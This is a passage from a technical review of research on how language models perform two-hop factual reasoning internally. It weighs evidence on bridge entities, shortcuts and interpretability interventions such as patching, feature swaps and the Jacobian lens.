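Clustering alone is not enough for the second hop, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the model must also learn how to use the clustered vector. When they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, cohesion did not rise in step with accuracy on II queries. In a three-hop version of the task, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy rose only gradually. Most of this evidence is correlational, but the patching experiments test causation by changing the vector and observing the answer.

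### Whether success on OI queries is generalisation

The two studies agree on most of the mechanism but disagree about what to call the result. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* treats success on OI queries as a later stage of generalisation, caused by vectors becoming consistent across contexts. Ye and colleagues call that success illusory and write that the model "cheats".

The argument rests on token order. The single-fact prompt "'Sir Duke', singer" is also the beginning of the two-hop prompt "'Sir Duke', singer, mother", so the vector at "singer" is the same in both. Training on single facts moves that vector towards a region from which the model can predict "Wonder", where the vectors for the many I facts that lead to Wonder already form a cluster. Once the "Sir Duke" vector joins the cluster, the second hop works because the model has already learned that hop from the cluster's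 vectors during two-hop training. On this view, the first hop has the same role in both kinds of prompt, and the model hasn't learned to carry a fact over from one role to another.

Two of their ablations support this. When they removed the single I facts from training but kept the O facts and the two-hop examples, the model failed on OI queries. When they varied the proportion of I facts, the model succeeded on OI queries at 80% and failed at 50% and 30%.

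The model does generalise in the ordinary sense. It correctly answers questions it has never seen, and it does so through the bridge, since patching the bridge's vector changes the answer as expected. But the argument of Ye and colleagues does establish that this generalisation depends on the prompt's format, which matters for natural language. The toy prompts correspond to "'Sir Duke''s singer's mother", in which the first hop comes before any mention of the second. In "The mother of the singer of 'Sir Duke'", the word "mother" comes first and can influence the vector at the end of the description. Two-hop and single-fact prompts then no longer share a beginning, so the automatic transfer from single facts is less certain. None of these experiments tested that word order.

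### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts the lower layers hold, one remedy is to teach the upper layers those facts directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* did this after ordinary training. It collected the layer-5 vectors for entities and relations from two-hop training examples, fed pairs of them into layer 6 as if they were O facts, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answer. Accuracy on IO and OO queries rose substantially, although the model saw no two-hop examples containing O facts. But this method requires locating the bridge's vector and running a separate stage of training.

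In a looped transformer, the lower four layers and the upper four layers have the same weights, so the model in effect runs one four-layer block twice. Any fact that the block learns from single-fact training is therefore available to the second pass as well. The second pass still has to receive the bridge in a usable form. The two-hop training examples push the model toward this, because the same weights must process both names from the prompt and bridges from the first pass.

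As expected, the similarity between the bridge at layer 5 and its input form at layer 1 rose from −0.003 to 0.81, and the same measure for the second relation rose from 0.31 to 0.85. The study also included Llama-style versions, and both kinds of model were trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata5M, a large dataset drawn from Wikidata. The table gives accuracy for the looped models.

| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
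|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT style, invented symbols | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama style, invented symbols | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT style, Wikidata5M | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama style, Wikidata5M | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Looping clearly helps on the symbolic data, where ordinary training left accuracy on IO and OO queries near zero, but the size of the gain is less certain. In an appendix to the same study, the looped model's accuracy is about 60% on OO queries and 80% on OI queries, well below the first row of the table. Model depth may explain the difference. In another appendix, looped models with more layers did better on the harder queries, and a four-layer one reached only about 10% on OO queries.

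On Wikidata5M, the study reports no accuracy for a model without a loop, so the natural-language rows show how well looped models do but not how much looping adds. The researchers tried to limit shortcuts by capping each answer at 20% of the paths with the same pair of relations. A model guessing from the relations alone would therefore score well below 62%. But real facts offer other shortcuts. A person and their father usually come from the same country, so a model could answer "the country of the father of X" by giving X's own country.

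Two further experiments separate the effects of the loop. In the first, the researchers kept separate weights but also trained the upper four layers on all the single facts, feeding them the input embeddings directly. Accuracy on IO queries rose to nearly 100%, which suggests that the missing copy of the fact was the main obstacle for those queries. But accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6% on OI queries and reached only about 4% on OO queries. In the second, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts and used the full model only for two-hop examples. Accuracy reached 25% on OI queries and 15% on OO queries. Giving both halves the same facts recovers part of the loop's benefit, but sharing the weights works considerably better.

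Even the looped model is less accurate than models trained to use chain of thought. According to the study, earlier work on the same kind of data reached nearly 100% on OO queries by training models to write out the bridge. The model then reads the written bridge as an ordinary token, which puts it in the input form.

### Mapping an entity to itself

Lin and colleagues change the training data but not the architecture. For every bridge entity, they add an example whose prompt and answer are both that entity, which they call an identity bridge. The example forces the model to connect reading "Wonder" with predicting "Wonder". Their task is harder than the one above in one respect, because their default training set contains no two-hop examples.

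Without the identity examples, they took the vector that a GPT-2 model produced after a first hop and inserted it at the bridge's position in a second-hop prompt. They tested both in-distribution and out-of-distribution relations, and the model could not produce the answer for the out-of-distribution ones. With the identity examples, GPT-2 answered some two-hop queries correctly in every setting they tried, and several newer designs were nearly perfect in the simplest setting. When they kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. Xu and colleagues report a larger contrast for GPT-2, with 99.7% accuracy with identity examples and 0% without.

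The theoretical explanation uses a model so simple that it ignores word order. Each token contributes a score for every possible answer, and the model adds the scores:

$$f(X) = \sum_t E_{x_t} W_{\text{proj}}$$

A simplified version of the proof by Lin and colleagues needs only four scores. It leaves out the relation tokens and the terms that vanish when there are many entities.

| Token in the prompt | Score for "Wonder" | Score for "Lula" |
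|---|---|---|
| "Superstition" | 1 | $x$ |
| "Wonder" | 2 | 1 |

For the first hop, the song's score for its singer must be at least 1 higher than its score for any other singer. For the second hop, Wonder's score for Lula must be at least 1 higher than its score for any other mother. In the identity example, the score of "Wonder" on its own for "Wonder" must be at least 1 higher than its score for "Lula", so the score for "Wonder" has to be 2. No training example determines $x$, and the two-hop answer depends on it.

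Gradient descent settles it. For this kind of model, prolonged training tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours tables whose rows are multiples of each other. For a two-by-two table $M$ it is

$$\|M\|_* = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} M_{ij}^2 + 2\,|\det M|} = \sqrt{6 + x^2 + 2\,|1 - 2x|}$$

This equals 2.83 at $x = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 2.5 at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the row for "Superstition" is exactly half the row for "Wonder". The table therefore favours Lula for the song, although no example taught this preference. Without the identity example, the 2 in the table can be 0, and then $x = 0$ gives the lowest possible norm, 2, with no preference for Lula. For the full model, Lin and colleagues prove under one technical assumption that the right answer always wins with identity examples, provided there are enough entities, and always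 loses without them.

The proof also shows that this is not really a second hop, because the song's own token now favours Lula and the model could give the answer without identifying the singer. Xu and colleagues test this with prompts that contain only the head entity and the second relation, the equivalent of "The mother of 'Superstition' is". Their models succeed because training gives the head entity and the bridge nearly the same vector (a similarity of 0.96 in GPT-2 with identity examples, against 0.02 without). Biran and colleagues used similar prompts to detect shortcuts.

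This kind of shortcut fails when one head entity leads to several bridges. If the model knows both the director and the star of a film, for example, the film must raise the scores of both the director's mother and the star's mother, and a model that only adds up scores can't choose between them. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, accuracy fell in both the simple model and GPT-2. They take this to mean that standard transformers learn the shortcut too. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights more heavily during training, recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the vector after "'Superstition', singer" moved towards the vector that represents Wonder when a prompt names him, which is closer to a genuine two-step process. The evidence for that movement is a two-dimensional projection of six examples per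 setting, so it is suggestive at best.

### From toy models to pretrained ones

The conditions in these experiments are unusual. According to the figures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, ordinary training ran for 3.5 million steps on batches of 4,096 examples from a set of 313,600, so the model saw each example about 46,000 times. Most facts in pretraining text surely recur far less often. The training set also had 7.2 two-hop examples for every I fact, and generalisation in this setting reportedly needs a ratio above about 5.4. The ratio is about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark built from real facts, according to *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which the same study cites. Ye and colleagues defend the high ratio by arguing that chains of facts are probably more common in real text than isolated facts. They also describe their results as preliminary guidance on large language models,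 whose knowledge is far richer.

Pretrained models have had plenty of practice at repeating text. Lin and colleagues asked checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, to repeat bridge entities from TwoHopFact. Accuracy was consistently high, and they inferred that pretraining supplies an identity bridge. But a model can repeat a word by using attention to copy it from the prompt, so this accuracy is weak evidence that the output form of an unwritten entity works as an input to a later lookup.

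They also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts from TwoHopFact. When a model then answered the two-hop query correctly, its probability for the answer also rose on a prompt without the first relation, such as one that asks in which city a novel was born. They interpret this as a direct link from head entity to answer. But a novel has no birthplace, so a model may well fill in the author on its own. Better knowledge of the author would then raise the same probability without a direct link.

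The strongest parallel in a pretrained model is GPT-J, which could often use a fact edited into its shallow layers as a first hop but almost never as a second hop, much like the contrast between OI and IO queries. OLMo-7B fits less well. Feng and colleagues taught it new facts as plain statements, and these still worked fairly well as second hops, whereas a toy transformer trained only on single facts would have been at chance. Something in OLMo's pretraining had therefore prepared its upper layers to use facts taught only as statements, perhaps because natural text contains so many chained facts of the same type. The rescues by back-patching also suggest that the two forms are somewhat compatible, since a vector from an upper layer couldn't start a lookup in a lower one if it bore no resemblance to that layer's usual input.

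## The view that models often answer without computing the bridge

The third explanation is that a network may go straight from "mother" and "Superstition" to a name without representing Stevie Wonder. The explanations based on lateness and form both assume instead that the network identifies Wonder and then fails to get from him to his mother.

The view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model can reach a right answer, such as "Lula", without computing the bridge. The second is that a model that knows both facts gets the query wrong because it never computed the bridge. The first claim could be true and the second false, since direct routes might be common and reliable while failures came from computing the bridge too late. To support the second claim, researchers would at least have to find the bridge missing more often when a model fails than when it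 succeeds.

### Right answers with no trace of the bridge

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick look for the bridge in 18 two-step tasks. Nine of the tasks chain facts, such as landmark to country to capital, or film to director to birth year. Three ask for the translation of a word's antonym, and the others use arithmetic, spelling or colours. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new input. The prompts don't name either relation, to avoid nudging the model towards working in steps. In one task, the model sees ten song titles paired with their performers' birth years, then "Heartbreak Hotel", and has to answer 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born.

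They focused on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the tokens of the input and those after it, and recorded the reciprocal rank of the bridge's first token, which is 1 if the token ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth. The highest value across the layers shows how strongly the bridge appears. They included only examples where the model got both single steps and the two-step question right, and only tasks with at least ten such examples. This excluded six tasks, including the one about singers' birth years, which is the closest to the "Superstition" query.

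The remaining 12 tasks differed sharply. In nearly every antonym-to-Spanish example, the English antonym became readable on the way to the answer, so that "bogus" led to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". In almost every film example, the model produced the director's birth year with no readable sign of the director. Examples were more evenly spread when the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result. Across all tasks, 82% of examples had a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5, as did 77% to 85% in four other models. Khandelwal and Pavlick don't report how the 82% divides between the two extremes, so the overall share of correct answers with no trace of a bridge is unknown.

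The film result could arise even if the model uses the director to work out the full year. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1942" is "194". The analysed forward pass only had to produce the decade, and a film's title may be enough to suggest that. The model might need the director only for the last digit, which it generates in the next pass.

They also tested whether the readable bridges affect the answer, by patching vectors between tasks that share a first step. They took a vector from a run that asked for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a run that asked for the Spanish translation of another's. If the vector held the first word's antonym, the model should now favour the Spanish translation of that antonym. The score for that translation rose by 0.20 on average, while the score for the original answer fell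 by 0.95. The score for the German translation also rose, by 0.24, so the vector held more than the antonym. The effects were smaller for products and their manufacturers, and weakest in examples where no manufacturer had been readable, which supports the idea that the model relies less on the bridge in those examples.

### When one shift leads from head to answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that the model skips the bridge when the whole two-step task amounts to a single shift in its vector space. With $\bar{e}_x$ for the average input vector of the head entity's tokens and $u_y$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to the answer's first token, they fitted

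$$u_y \approx \bar{e}_x + t$$

where $t$ is one vector shared by every example of a task. If a single $t$ led from every film to its director's birth year, a network could add it and ignore the director. They fitted $t$ on 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual $u_y$ on the others. The better the shift fitted a task, the less readable its bridge was. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks ($r^2 = 0.65$), and for 66% on average over the five models. They suggest that pretraining turns some two-step functions into units of their own, and that models work in steps only for the rest.

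The evidence for this is weaker than the correlation suggests. It comes from 12 tasks, three of which are the same antonym task in different languages. Even treating all 12 as independent, the usual 95% interval for $r^2$ runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Replacing the logit lens with a form of Patchscopes lowered $r^2$ to 0.30. Cosine similarity may also measure the wrong thing. If the output vectors for years all point in roughly the same direction, one shift will land near all of them and score well, even though it doesn't distinguish 1935 from 1942. This would fit another result from the same study, that how well a shift represents the second step alone also predicted the readability of the bridge ($r^2 = 0.51$), while how well it represents the first step did not ($r^2 = 0.02$).

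Leaving out the relations doesn't always lead a model to skip the bridge. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B, a larger open model, similar puzzles, such as a list of cities paired with capitals that ends in "Oshawa". The evidence suggests that the model first forms a representation of the bridge country, Canada, and then gets to Ottawa.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge

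If a model chains its facts, the first bridge should become readable at the head entity before the answer becomes readable at the final token. Liu and colleagues tested this order with Patchscopes on questions of two to four hops, which have one to three bridges. The table gives the mean layer at which each bridge or answer first becomes readable, for questions where the model answered both the full question and every single hop correctly. The figures in brackets are from the strictest filter applied within each question.

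| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge, head entity | Answer, final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.4 (4.9) | 8.4 (9.5) |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.6 (4.4) | 5.1 (6.5) |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.4 (4.6) | 9.5 (11.6) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.6 (5.4) | 10.1 (11.5) |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.1 (4.7) | 4.6 (7.4) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.6 (5.9) | 4.2 (5.1) |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the entities become readable at the final token in the reverse of the order that a chain requires: the answer at layer 4.2, the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. This is the layer-order inversion in the paper's title.

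Liu and colleagues say that the inversion strengthens with the number of hops, but the averages show an inversion in only one of the six rows. GPT-J never has one by this comparison. On four-hop questions, its answer becomes readable about four layers after the first bridge, or seven with the filter, though that row is based on 42 questions. GPT-J shows a weaker inversion within the final token, where the answer to a four-hop question becomes readable at layer 9.5 and the first bridge at 13.0. Even in Llama 3 8B, a filter applied across the whole dataset cuts the four-hop gap from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

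Liu and colleagues report no inversion in either model on two-hop queries, which is true of the averages but not of individual queries. Among the Llama 3 8B cases where both the first bridge and the answer were readable, the answer came strictly first in 37% of the 258 two-hop queries, 46% of the 185 three-hop ones and 70% of the 116 four-hop ones. Taken literally, the two-hop readings would mean that the model had an answer before a bridge in those 37% of queries.

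Patchscopes produces chance matches in early layers, so it is risky to take its early matches literally. If longer chains end more often in common entities, such as languages or continents, the inversion will grow with the number of hops even if the model works the same way. A simple control would be to search the same continuations for the answer to a different question of the same type. If that wrong answer appeared just as early, the inversion would be an artefact.

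*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on questions of up to four hops, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of" a named person. Probes, small classifiers trained to read an entity from a vector, found all the bridges at the last token before the answer, with earlier hops in shallower layers as expected. Liu and colleagues object that such training may create this order, and that ordinary pretrained models need not share it.

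### Recall first, select later

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by extending Geva and colleagues' account of single-fact recall, in which MLPs collect an entity's attributes and attention later selects one. In their version, shallow MLP layers recall many related entities at once, each with some probability. They call this vertical recall when it happens through the layers at one token, and horizontal recall when it happens from token to token as the context builds up. By the final token of the "Superstition" query, the words "mother", "singer" and the song's title may already make "Lula" somewhat likely, before any layer has identified Wonder. Attention in the deeper layers then strengthens the entity that fits the question.

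They write the probability of an answer as a sum over routes $\pi$ through the network,

$$P(e_3 \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(e_3 \mid \pi, x)$$

and pick out two main ones. The hop-by-hop route succeeds with a probability that is the product of its steps, such as finding Wonder from the song and then Lula from Wonder. The direct route has no such product. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, a two-hop chain would succeed 64% of the time and a four-hop chain 41%, so direct recall would matter more as chains get longer. It would also matter more in weaker models, whose individual steps are less reliable. The equation organises the argument, but Liu and colleagues don't estimate any of its terms.

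Their causal evidence comes from adding noise to the head entity and pasting the disturbed activations into a clean run. In GPT-J, disturbing shallow layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the head entity's own token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. They take this as a sign that early recall at the end of the prompt guides the choice of answer. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last few tokens had a much weaker effect than disturbing the head entity.

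The two kinds of evidence therefore come from different models. In Llama 3 8B, answers appear early, but disturbing the layers where they appear has little effect. GPT-J depends on those layers, but its answers don't appear before the first bridge. The noise experiment also can't show what the shallow layers contain. The noise was added only to the head entity, so it changes activations at later tokens only through what they have picked up from that entity. A model that had merely copied the head entity to the end of the prompt, to do both hops there, would react in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe this part of their account as a hypothesis.

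### Removing the shortcuts

A model can also answer correctly because its training text linked the head to the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a query about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could produce that answer because the actress's name often appears near "United States", or because "United States" is a good guess after almost any sentence that ends in "the country of".

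Their dataset, SOCRATES, is designed to block both routes. They drafted about 100,000 test cases from Wikidata and removed every case in which any name for the head entity appears in the same document as any name for the answer. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched a stand-in of about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They also removed cases where another relation links the head to the answer. This step would remove the Johansson query, since she was born in the United States. For queries that go through the country of a university or a person, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone and dropped the query if either succeeded, because a name like "University of Washington" reveals the country.

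They used the filter of Biran and colleagues, which removes queries that a model can still answer when the prompt leaves out the head entity or the first relation. They also excluded cases where a model wrote out the bridge before its answer. They then measured the share of the remaining two-hop queries that a model got right when it knew both single facts, which is roughly the complement of the compositionality gap.

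On a comparison set with nearly the same mix of relations but none of these filters, models scored about three times higher. Yang and colleagues also checked Compositional Celebrities, the dataset that Press and colleagues built to measure the compositionality gap. In 85% of its queries, the person and the answer appear together in at least one document of a single public corpus. A right answer on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model went through the bridge, though this doesn't prove that models used those co-occurrences. Lin and colleagues go further and call shortcut-like memorisation widespread in modern language models, based on their fine-tuning experiments with TwoHopFact.

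Of the 41 models that Yang and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 8.4% over the whole dataset, and GPT-4o, with 7.6%. Scores differed greatly between kinds of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a query for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is based, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% right and GPT-4o got 84.5%. When the bridge was a year, as in the query about the Olympics, they got 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the 7,232 queries have a year as their bridge. Only 166 have a country, and 123 of those ask for a national anthem, so the high scores cover a narrow range of questions.

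The country result seems robust against shortcuts. For those queries, Yang and colleagues extended the search for shared documents to the roughly 400 billion pages indexed by Google. In the five models that still had at least 30 usable queries, the score fell by an average of only 3% of its value. They also ran a stricter check on OLMo 7B, an open model whose developers publish every training sequence in order. They found 110 queries for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training, and the head and the answer had never appeared together in a training sequence. The model answered 13 of these correctly at some stage, 12 of them only after learning both single facts. Direct associations therefore can't explain every success, even in a small model.

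### Whether a missing bridge explains the failures

The evidence so far concerns correct answers, and it supports the modest claim that models sometimes answer without a readable bridge and that shortcuts account for a good deal of some earlier scores. The claim about failures has much weaker support.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, within single tasks, the bridge is often plainly readable in examples where the model gives the wrong answer. Across tasks, the strength of the bridge's signal was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). When they pooled all the tasks, the bridge was less clear in failed examples than in successful ones. This at first seems to support the view that models often skip the bridge, but they attribute it mainly to the different mix of tasks in the two groups. Biran and colleagues found the bridge about as often in failed queries as in successful ones.

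Liu and colleagues argue that models fail either because the shallow layers don't recall the later entities strongly enough or because the deep attention layers don't raise the right one above its competitors. Neither cause requires the first bridge to be missing. The first bridge was much easier to read at the head entity when the model had both single facts than when it lacked one of them. For a two-hop query, this puts the problem at the answer, which fits the lateness and form explanations as well as it fits theirs. The later entities were harder to read in failed questions, but this may be partly because models are more likely to get common answers right, and common answers are also easier to find in the continuations.

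The strongest support for a missing bridge comes from the contrast between countries and years. Yang and colleagues applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B, an open model, on queries where it knew both facts. At the end of the description, the bridge was readable more often when it was a country than when it was a year, in line with the scores. They had replaced an example about Syria in the receiving prompt so that it wouldn't lead the model to name countries. But the prompt's examples still describe a video game, an actor and a company, which may make it worse at drawing out a year than a country. They treat the rate at which the bridge was readable as a lower bound. The two types of question also differ in many other ways. For instance, a year is connected to thousands of unrelated events, so the second hop may be harder as well.

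Models answer far more two-hop queries correctly when they write out the bridge. With chain of thought, GPT-4o correctly answered 92.8% of the queries for which it knew both facts, compared with 7.6% without. In 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures with chain of thought, it had written the wrong bridge. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" left its score at 6.1%. The benefit of writing the bridge doesn't prove that the model lacked it, because a written bridge would also fix the other two problems. It enters the network at the first layer, so it isn't too late, and it is an ordinary word, which is the form the layers learned to look up.

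### Bridges that the tools miss

A finding that the bridge is absent depends on the method used to look for it. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) show how much the method can matter in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They took 500 TwoHopFact queries that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered correctly without chain of thought, such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the bridge is Plato. They inserted the vector from every layer and token into a prompt designed to elicit its meaning, generated ten descriptions, and counted the bridge as found if any description named it.

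With this ordinary form of the method, they found the bridge in 56.4% of the queries. They then trained a small adapter to adjust each vector before inserting it,

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ a vector, 4,097 parameters in all. The language model itself stayed unchanged. They trained the adapter on vectors for Wikipedia topics, each paired with descriptions of the topic, and never on two-hop questions. With it they found the bridge in 91.0% of the 500 queries. Linear probes, one for each layer, found it in 85.6%. Of the 218 queries in which the ordinary method had found nothing, the adapter therefore found the bridge in most.

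The search makes hundreds of attempts at each token, so chance matches are again a concern, and an adapter trained on encyclopedia topics may tend to name well-known people and places. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Detection typically began only at the token where the model could first infer the bridge, such as "Republic". Where both methods succeeded, 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions named the bridge, compared with 0.4% for the ordinary method.

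The small transformers of Ye and colleagues could still use a bridge for the second hop after it no longer decoded as a word. When they gave a model an incentive to represent the bridge as a readable word, it did so at first but soon stopped. If pretrained models also drift towards unreadable forms, Khandelwal and Pavlick's logit lens results will overstate how often the bridge is absent, and their Patchscopes check may do the same.

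A better decoding method can show that the bridge is present, but not that the model used it. Pepper and colleagues didn't remove queries that a model can answer by a shortcut. Plato could be decodable at "Republic" as one of the book's attributes, even if the model went directly from the book to Athens. In the models of Ye and colleagues, the bridge was also decodable before the models could answer new two-hop queries.

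## Whether changing the stored bridge changes the answer

A bridge that researchers can decode may still have no effect on the answer, because vectors also contain information that the answer doesn't depend on. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* added a sentence with an irrelevant colour word to arithmetic word problems and then varied only that word. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on the differences between these prompts identified the colour with 99% to 100% accuracy.

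To find out whether a network uses the bridge, researchers change it and see whether the answer changes. They could delete Stevie Wonder from the vector, but deletion can damage other information, so a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Replacing him with Michael Jackson gives a more specific prediction. The prompt still contains "Superstition", but if later layers look up the mother of whichever singer is in the vector, the model should now answer "Katherine". Random damage is very unlikely to produce that name, and a model that relied on a stored association between the song and "Lula" would still answer "Lula".

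A successful swap shows that later layers can use a singer inserted at that position, but they might have been ignoring the singer already there. Deletion is the better test of whether they were using the original singer, because if the model still answers "Lula" after Wonder is deleted, it has another route to the answer.

When a model answers a query correctly, these tests can only distinguish chaining from a shortcut, because if the model used the bridge at all, the bridge must have arrived in time and in a usable form. The three explanations of failure make different predictions only on failed queries. Suppose a model fails the "Superstition" query, and a researcher replaces whatever singer its vector holds with Jackson. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming the model can name Jackson's mother when asked directly.

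| Intervention on the failed query | Bridge too late | Bridge in an unusable form | Bridge never computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert Jackson as an early layer represents his written name, at the layer where the first hop ends | no change | "Katherine" | "Katherine" |
| Insert Jackson as the model inferred him in another failed query, at a much earlier layer | "Katherine" | no change | no such vector exists |

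Real failures may have several causes at once, so the results would be less tidy than this.

### Replacing Texas with California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) swapped a bridge in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the bridge is Texas.

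They first built a replacement model that imitates the original but has 30 million learned features in place of the MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have meanings people can recognise from the texts that activate them. For each prompt, the replacement model keeps the original's attention patterns and adds error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

The next step is an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature drives other features and the output. Lindsey and colleagues removed the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by hand into clusters such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, Dallas activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to Austin.

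This graph describes the replacement model, so they tested its predictions on Claude itself. They inhibited one cluster at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

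To change the bridge from Texas to California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude reasons in two steps here but also uses a shortcut of the kind a model could learn from similar sentences in its training text. Inhibiting the Dallas features can't separate the two routes, because both start there. Replacing the Texas features is more informative, because a strong enough shortcut from Dallas to Austin would have kept the answer at "Austin". But the researchers could adjust the strength of the replacement. When they replaced Texas with something other than a U.S. state, they sometimes had to inject the new features more strongly to change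 the answer. The Texas route can therefore decide the answer, but the experiment doesn't show how much each route contributes when nobody intervenes.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample and existence proofs. Their intervention technique also fixes the activity of earlier layers, so some of the effects on other features agree with the graph by construction. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the Sacramento result.

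### Swapping words that the model hasn't written

Feature swaps require a replacement model, which is expensive to build. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a cheaper tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike the logit lens, it estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, by averaging the matrix of derivatives over many prompts and positions:

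$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ is the vector at the last layer, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The lens also gives every word $w$ a direction in the middle layer, $J_\ell^{\top} u_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's row in $W_U$. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the coordinates of $h_\ell$ along the two words' directions and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

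According to the summary in Huang and Wang's *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the swaps redirected the answers to two-hop questions and, in separate experiments, changed the answers to several questions about the same entity. If a single change to an unwritten country alters the answers about both its capital and its currency, the lens has probably found the country itself, because an association that leads only to the capital would not affect the answer about the currency.

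*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to names that span several tokens and swaps concepts between paired fill-in-the-blank prompts. Replacing one prompt's concept with its partner's promoted the partner's answer in 28% to 61% of trials, while random directions rarely produced a clean swap. Adding the new concept without removing the old one did nearly as well, at 20% to 58%. Deleting the old concept alone promoted the partner's answer in only 4% to 5% of trials, as expected, since nothing then points to the partner. The success of adding alone supports the caution that a swap can work through the concept it inserts, whatever role the original concept had.

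A lens may also miss the part of the vector that affects the answer. Huang and Wang describe an experiment by Kawada and Kellis (2026) on whether Llama and Qwen models accept an answer supplied in the prompt. Kawada and Kellis split each vector into the part that the Jacobian lens could reconstruct and the remainder, then swapped each part between runs that accepted the supplied answer and runs that didn't. Swapping the reconstructed part didn't change the acceptance rate, but swapping the remainder lowered it.

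### A readable bridge that the model doesn't use

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* found a clear case of a readable but unused bridge when it asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a city is located. It tested 1,038 pairs of prompts at two positions. The country was readable at both, so a probe alone would have suggested that the model used it at both.

Replacing the whole vector at the city's token with the one from another city's prompt changed the answer to the capital of the other city's country in 85% of pairs. This is weak evidence about the bridge, because the replacement also changes the city. The study therefore replaced only the part of the vector that distinguishes countries, found by averaging over cities. This changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did.

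At the last token of the prompt, replacing the country part of the vector had no effect, although the country was readable there. Replacing the whole vector changed the answer only from about layer 24 of 28, by which point the vector presumably already held the capital.

The model didn't use the copy of the country at the last token, so it didn't look up the capital there, even though many layers remained after the country reached that token. The capital must have come from an earlier position, such as the city's token, and then moved to the last token. Zahedi and colleagues (2026), whose work Huang and Wang also summarise, saw a similar difference in questions about capitals of states and countries. The bridge was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping it at the city's name redirected the answer more often.

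These results support early loading, whereas the erasure test by Zhang and colleagues pointed to late lookup in GPT-J, so models may differ. The country swap is also ambiguous because every country has one capital, so the directions that separate France from Japan may also separate Paris from Tokyo. If the network has already retrieved the capital at the city's token, a swap meant to change the country could change the capital directly.

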